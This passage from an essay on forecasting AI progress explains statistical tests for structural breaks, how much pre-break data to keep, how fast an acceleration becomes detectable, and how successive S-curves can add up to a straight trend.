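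The clearest way to tell the two explanations apart is to look at other companies. If nostalgebraist is right, a developer that has yet to scale up reinforcement learning should see its slope roughly double once, and OpenAI's slope should stay the same. If AI assistance is the main cause, OpenAI should see a second break as its own agents improve, even without a new training method. That break would appear in the industry record only if OpenAI was in the lead or caught up.

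## How to forecast when the trend may have changed

Someone who needs a forecast now has to make it before knowing whether OpenAI will speed up again. Economists face the same problem when they forecast growth and inflation, and over several decades they have developed tests for breaks and rules for how much old data to keep. Most of these methods assume far more data than any record of AI progress contains, so some of the advice applies to AI better than the rest.

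### Testing for a break

In 1960 the economist Gregory Chow published a test for a break at a known date. The analyst fits one line to all *n* points, then separate lines to the points before and after the date. If the single line leaves a sum of squared residuals *S*₀, and the separate lines leave *S*₁ and *S*₂, the test statistic is

$$F = \frac{(S_0 - S_1 - S_2)/k}{(S_1 + S_2)/(n - 2k)}$$

where *k* is the number of parameters in each line, two for a straight one. The numerator is the improvement per added parameter, and the denominator estimates the variance of the noise. Without a break, *F* should be close to 1.

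Suppose a record has 20 points, and splitting it cuts the sum of squared residuals from 30 to 18. Then *F* is (12/2)/(18/16), or 5.3. Large-sample versions of the test use *kF*, which is 10.7 here. Without a break, *kF* would exceed 5.99 only 5% of the time, so this break looks real.

The 5% figure no longer holds if the analyst found the date by searching the data, because every candidate date is another chance for noise to resemble a break. Andrews (1993), in *Tests for Parameter Instability and Structural Change with Unknown Change Point*, explained that the usual theory doesn't apply because the date is a parameter that exists only if there is a break. Andrews then worked out how large the biggest statistic over all the dates tends to be when nothing has changed. In the corrected table that Andrews (2003) published under the same title, the 5% threshold for two parameters is 11.72 if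 the search leaves out the first and last 15% of the data. The example's statistic of 10.7 is above the 5.99 threshold for Chow's test but below this one. An analyst who searched for the date but still used 5.99 would find a break in roughly a third of the records that have none.

Even the higher threshold is too lenient for short records. In his forecasting lectures, *Structural Breaks*, Hansen (2012) tested about 200 quarters of American economic growth for a break and got a *p*-value of 0.008 from Andrews's theory. He then simulated many series with no break, ran the same search on each, and counted how often the statistic was at least as large as the original. This gave a *p*-value of 0.106, which is not significant. Records of AI progress are much shorter than 200 points. Andrews's thresholds also assume that the explanatory variables don't trend, but a calendar date does, so simulation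 is safer for AI records.

Bai and Perron (1998), in *Estimating and Testing Linear Models with Multiple Structural Changes*, extended the theory to several breaks. The analyst tests no break against one, then one against two, and stops when another break no longer improves the fit significantly. This is an alternative to choosing the number of breaks with a criterion such as the BIC. Casini and Perron report that locating the breaks one at a time, starting with the largest, can fail for breaks in a linear trend, the kind that AI forecasters look for.

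A significant result doesn't show that the trend broke. The classical tests assume a straight trend within each segment, as *Detecting acceleration in global mean temperature using supralinear trends* (2026) points out, so a smooth curve can also produce a large test statistic. For example, fitting separate lines to the two halves of a perfect parabola, which has no break, removes 15/16 of the squared error that a single line leaves.

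The standard search also skips the most recent data, which matter most to a forecaster. In a record of 20 points, leaving out 15% at each end rules out finding a break within the last three. Hansen describes another test, by Andrews, for breaks this recent. It compares the misfit of the newest points with that of every earlier stretch of the same length. Three new points and 17 old ones give only 15 such stretches, which is too few to establish much.

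Dating a break is even harder. Hansen's best estimate of when American growth changed was the end of 1980, with a 90% interval three years wide. A more cautious method gave an interval from 1981 to 2011, which doesn't include the best estimate.

### Old data or new data

Suppose a time horizon grew by 1.7 doublings a year until a break and by 3.0 afterward, which are doubling times of about seven months and four months. Individual models scatter around the trend by 0.5 doublings, and a new record arrives every six weeks. The standard error of a fitted slope is

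$$\text{SE} = \frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{\sum_i (t_i - \bar{t}\,)^2}}$$

where σ is the noise, *t*ᵢ the date of each point and *t̄* the average date. Five points over the six months after the break give a standard error of 1.3 doublings a year, as large as the change itself. A 90% interval around the true slope would run from 0.9 to 5.1, or from a doubling time of 13 months to one of less than two and a half. Nine points over a year bring the standard error down to 0.5, because the sum grows with both the number of points and the square of the time they span.

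The table shows how keeping some old data reduces this noise but biases the estimate toward the old pace. Each row shows the result of fitting one line to all the new points and the old ones kept, assuming the trend bends at the break without jumping. The typical error is the square root of the sum of the squares of bias and noise. All figures are in doublings a year.

| Old data kept | Bias after 6 months | Noise | Typical error | Bias after 1 year | Noise | Typical error |
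|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1.26 | 1.26 | 0 | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| 3 months | −0.37 | 0.76 | 0.84 | −0.17 | 0.38 | 0.42 |
| 6 months | −0.65 | 0.52 | 0.83 | −0.36 | 0.30 | 0.46 |
| 1 year | −0.94 | 0.30 | 0.99 | −0.65 | 0.20 | 0.68 |
| 4 years | −1.25 | 0.06 | 1.25 | −1.16 | 0.05 | 1.16 |
| Average of the five slopes | −0.64 | 0.46 | 0.79 | −0.47 | 0.24 | 0.52 |

Six months after the break, a forecaster who uses only new data does no better than one who uses everything. Both do much worse than someone who keeps three to six months of old data. After a year the new data are good enough to use alone, though a little old data still helps.

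A forecaster who knows the date of the break can also fit two lines that must meet there. The old data fix the starting level of the new line without pulling down its slope. With four years of old data, the new line's slope has a standard error of 0.85 after six months and 0.36 after a year. But this works only if the curve doesn't jump at the break. Six months after the break, an unnoticed jump of half a doubling would raise the estimated slope by 1.1 doublings a year, almost as much as the real change.

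### Choosing a window or averaging several

Pesaran and Timmermann (2006) proved a general version of this result in *Selection of Estimation Window in the Presence of Breaks*. Forecasters often do best to keep some data from before a break, and they should keep more of it when the break is small, when the data have become noisier since, or when few new points are available, as is nearly always true in AI.

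The best amount of pre-break data to keep depends on the date and size of the break, which a forecaster has to estimate. Pesaran and Timmermann tested several methods on simulated series of 100 to 200 observations. When a small break came after observation 25, the estimated date averaged 16, so forecasters would have unknowingly kept too much old data. Using such estimates to calculate how much old data to keep usually gave slightly worse forecasts than dropping everything before the estimated break. For large breaks, which are easier to date, dropping the old data did well.

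For small breaks, it was better not to estimate a date. One method that did particularly well in this case fits the same model to many windows with different starting points and takes the simple average of the forecasts. When there was no break, it increased squared error by only two or three percent. The last row of the table above gives this kind of average. After six months it is more accurate than any other row, because the short windows are noisy, the long ones are biased, and averaging reduces the noise while limiting the bias. After a year it only ties with the new data alone.

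Hansen read the same simulations and recommended the simple rule of testing for a break, estimating its date and using only the data after it. I think that is poor advice for most AI trends, because the simulated series had at least 25 observations after the break and an AI forecaster may have five. With so few points, averaging across windows is a better default.

*Does modeling a structural break improve forecast accuracy?* (Boot and Pick, 2019) calculates when a break is too small to be worth modelling. If the break's date is known, a fit to the full record forecasts at least as well as a fit to the new data alone until the true difference between the two regimes' forecasts exceeds one standard error of the estimated difference. The usual tests check whether the difference is zero, but a forecaster needs to know whether it exceeds that threshold. Showing this at the 5% level takes an estimated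 difference of about 2.6 standard errors, compared with 2.0 in an ordinary test.

In a large collection of economic and financial series, Andrews's test indicated two to three times as many breaks as mattered for forecasting. Forecasts were substantially more accurate when they allowed only for the breaks that mattered.

For the slopes in the example, this rule puts the break-even point at almost exactly six months, when the change of 1.3 is about one standard error. After a year the change is 2.5 standard errors, on average still short of the 2.6 needed for significance. A forecaster who waited for a significant result would still be using all the old data, and their forecast would have more than twice the error of one based on the new data alone. Significance is therefore too strict a standard for deciding how to forecast, though it is a sensible one for announcing a break.

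An analyst running an out-of-sample test must choose where the fitted data end and the test data begin. Hansen and Timmermann (2011) found that trying several split points can more than triple the rate of false positives. Analysts can avoid this by fixing the split in advance or by reporting the results for every reasonable split.

### How soon a faster pace becomes visible

In the example above, the change in slope takes ten and a half months to reach twice its standard error. In Epoch AI's simulations, a doubled pace became detectable within two or three months because the assumptions were different.

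*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* simulated a decade in which capability rose steadily and then, at a single date, began rising two, four or eight times as fast. A typical run had 600 models and 30 benchmarks, and each model was tested on a random quarter of the benchmarks. The difficulty of new benchmarks kept rising at the old pace. The paper then estimated every model's capability from its scores, fitted two lines to the frontier and flagged an acceleration if the second line was steep enough compared with the first.

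Noise had the largest effect on detection time. Raising it from half the baseline to four times the baseline made detection take 4.1 times as long on average. Detection was 27% faster when every model sped up than when only a quarter did. The size of the acceleration made surprisingly little difference. In one of the paper's illustrative settings, the noise equals about one month of progress, while the 0.5 doublings in the example above equal about three and a half months at the old pace.

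The method detected accelerations quickly but raised many false alarms. When the simulated pace never changed, it still reported an acceleration 38% of the time on average, and between 14% and 54% depending on the noise and the length of the record. If a forecaster thinks there is a 20% chance that progress has just doubled in speed, and the method always catches a real doubling, an alarm raises that probability to only 40% at the average false-alarm rate. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* therefore recommends using the method to flag possible accelerations that need other evidence. The method would not have raised an alarm over the 2024 acceleration, because its estimate of 1.95 fell just below the threshold of 2.

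Real accelerations may also be gradual, as *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* acknowledges, and a gradual change is harder to separate from noise than a sudden one. Data revisions further delay detection. *Current Trends in the Analysis of Canadian Productivity Growth* looked for a decline in productivity growth since 1990 and found that its conclusions varied considerably from year to year as statisticians revised old figures and added new ones. Conclusions about AI trends could change in the same way when METR and Epoch AI revise their scores.

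### Many S-curves can make a straight line

The best argument for fitting a single line is that overall progress can be steady even when the methods behind it keep changing. The gains from each method often follow an S-curve, but another method may take over before they level off. Chipmakers kept up with Moore's law for decades while replacing one production technique after another. A forecaster who fitted a new trend to each technique would have predicted too much progress by using its best years and too little by using its last.

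Suppose a new method arrives every *d* years and eventually adds *A* points to a capability score:

$$C(t) = \sum_j \frac{A}{1 + e^{-(t - jd)/w}}$$

*w* sets how long each method takes to deliver its gains, but it doesn't affect the average slope, which is *A*/*d*. Suppose a new method worth 10 points arrives every year. If each method takes two years to go from 10% to 90% of its gain, the overall pace stays within 1% of 10 points a year, and no one could tell from the total that methods had changed. If each takes one year, the pace varies between 8 and 12 points a year. If each takes six months, it varies between 2 and 22, and a forecaster would see a series of breaks even though the long-run pace stayed the same.

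Some evidence from AI supports this view. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* tested a straight-line forecast from the start of September 2024, just before the first reasoning models, a date chosen as the least favourable. Over the following year, the forecast was only slightly too low.

But a year is a short test of a slope, and by 2026 a single line fitted to the ECI record was off by nearly 5 points. Under the formula, a straight line works over the long run only if new methods are about as valuable as the old ones and arrive about as often. It fails if *A* grows, if *d* shrinks, or if the next method doesn't come. Training compute left its old trend this way around 2010, when developers began increasing their budgets on top of the gains from better chips. If AI systems now help researchers find new methods sooner, *d* will keep shrinking.

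Even when the condition holds, the long-run trend line may not be useful for a short forecast. If methods deliver their gains quickly and the next one is two years away, the current method's curve will predict the next six months better than the trend line will.

### Breaks that haven't happened yet

All of these methods look for past breaks. A model with a break next March makes the same predictions about data up to today as a model with no break, so both fit equally well. The same is true for a break in any later month, with any new slope, so we can't use the fit to choose between future dates, however much past data we have. For this reason, Pesaran and Timmermann assume that no break occurs in the forecast period. They note that without this assumption, the best forecast has to account for how large new breaks tend to be.

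One way to put a probability on a future break is to count past ones. If breaks arrive at random at a rate of λ a year, the chance of at least one in the next *h* years is

$$P = 1 - e^{-\lambda h}.$$

With one break in seven years, λ is about 0.14 per year and the chance of another break within two years is 25%. But one break is too few to estimate λ precisely. Its 90% interval runs from 0.007 to 0.68, which puts the chance anywhere from 1.5% to 74%. Forecasters can narrow this range by counting breaks in similar records, though they have to judge which records are similar.

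Knowing what causes trends to change helps more, because people can roughly estimate when some limits will arrive, such as the shortage of fresh text or the end of ever-longer training runs. A forecaster can assign a separate probability to each such cause and use the general rate only for surprises.

The forecast then becomes a mixture of outcomes with and without a break. Suppose a time horizon is growing by 3.0 doublings a year, there is a one-in-three chance of a break in the next two years, and a break is equally likely to raise or lower the pace by 1.3 doublings a year. Over those two years, the horizon grows 64-fold without a break, and 26-fold or 158-fold with a break halfway through. The central forecast barely moves, but a slowdown and a speedup each have a probability of about 17%, while a 90% interval leaves only 5% on each side. The interval must therefore extend well into the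 outcomes that follow each kind of break.
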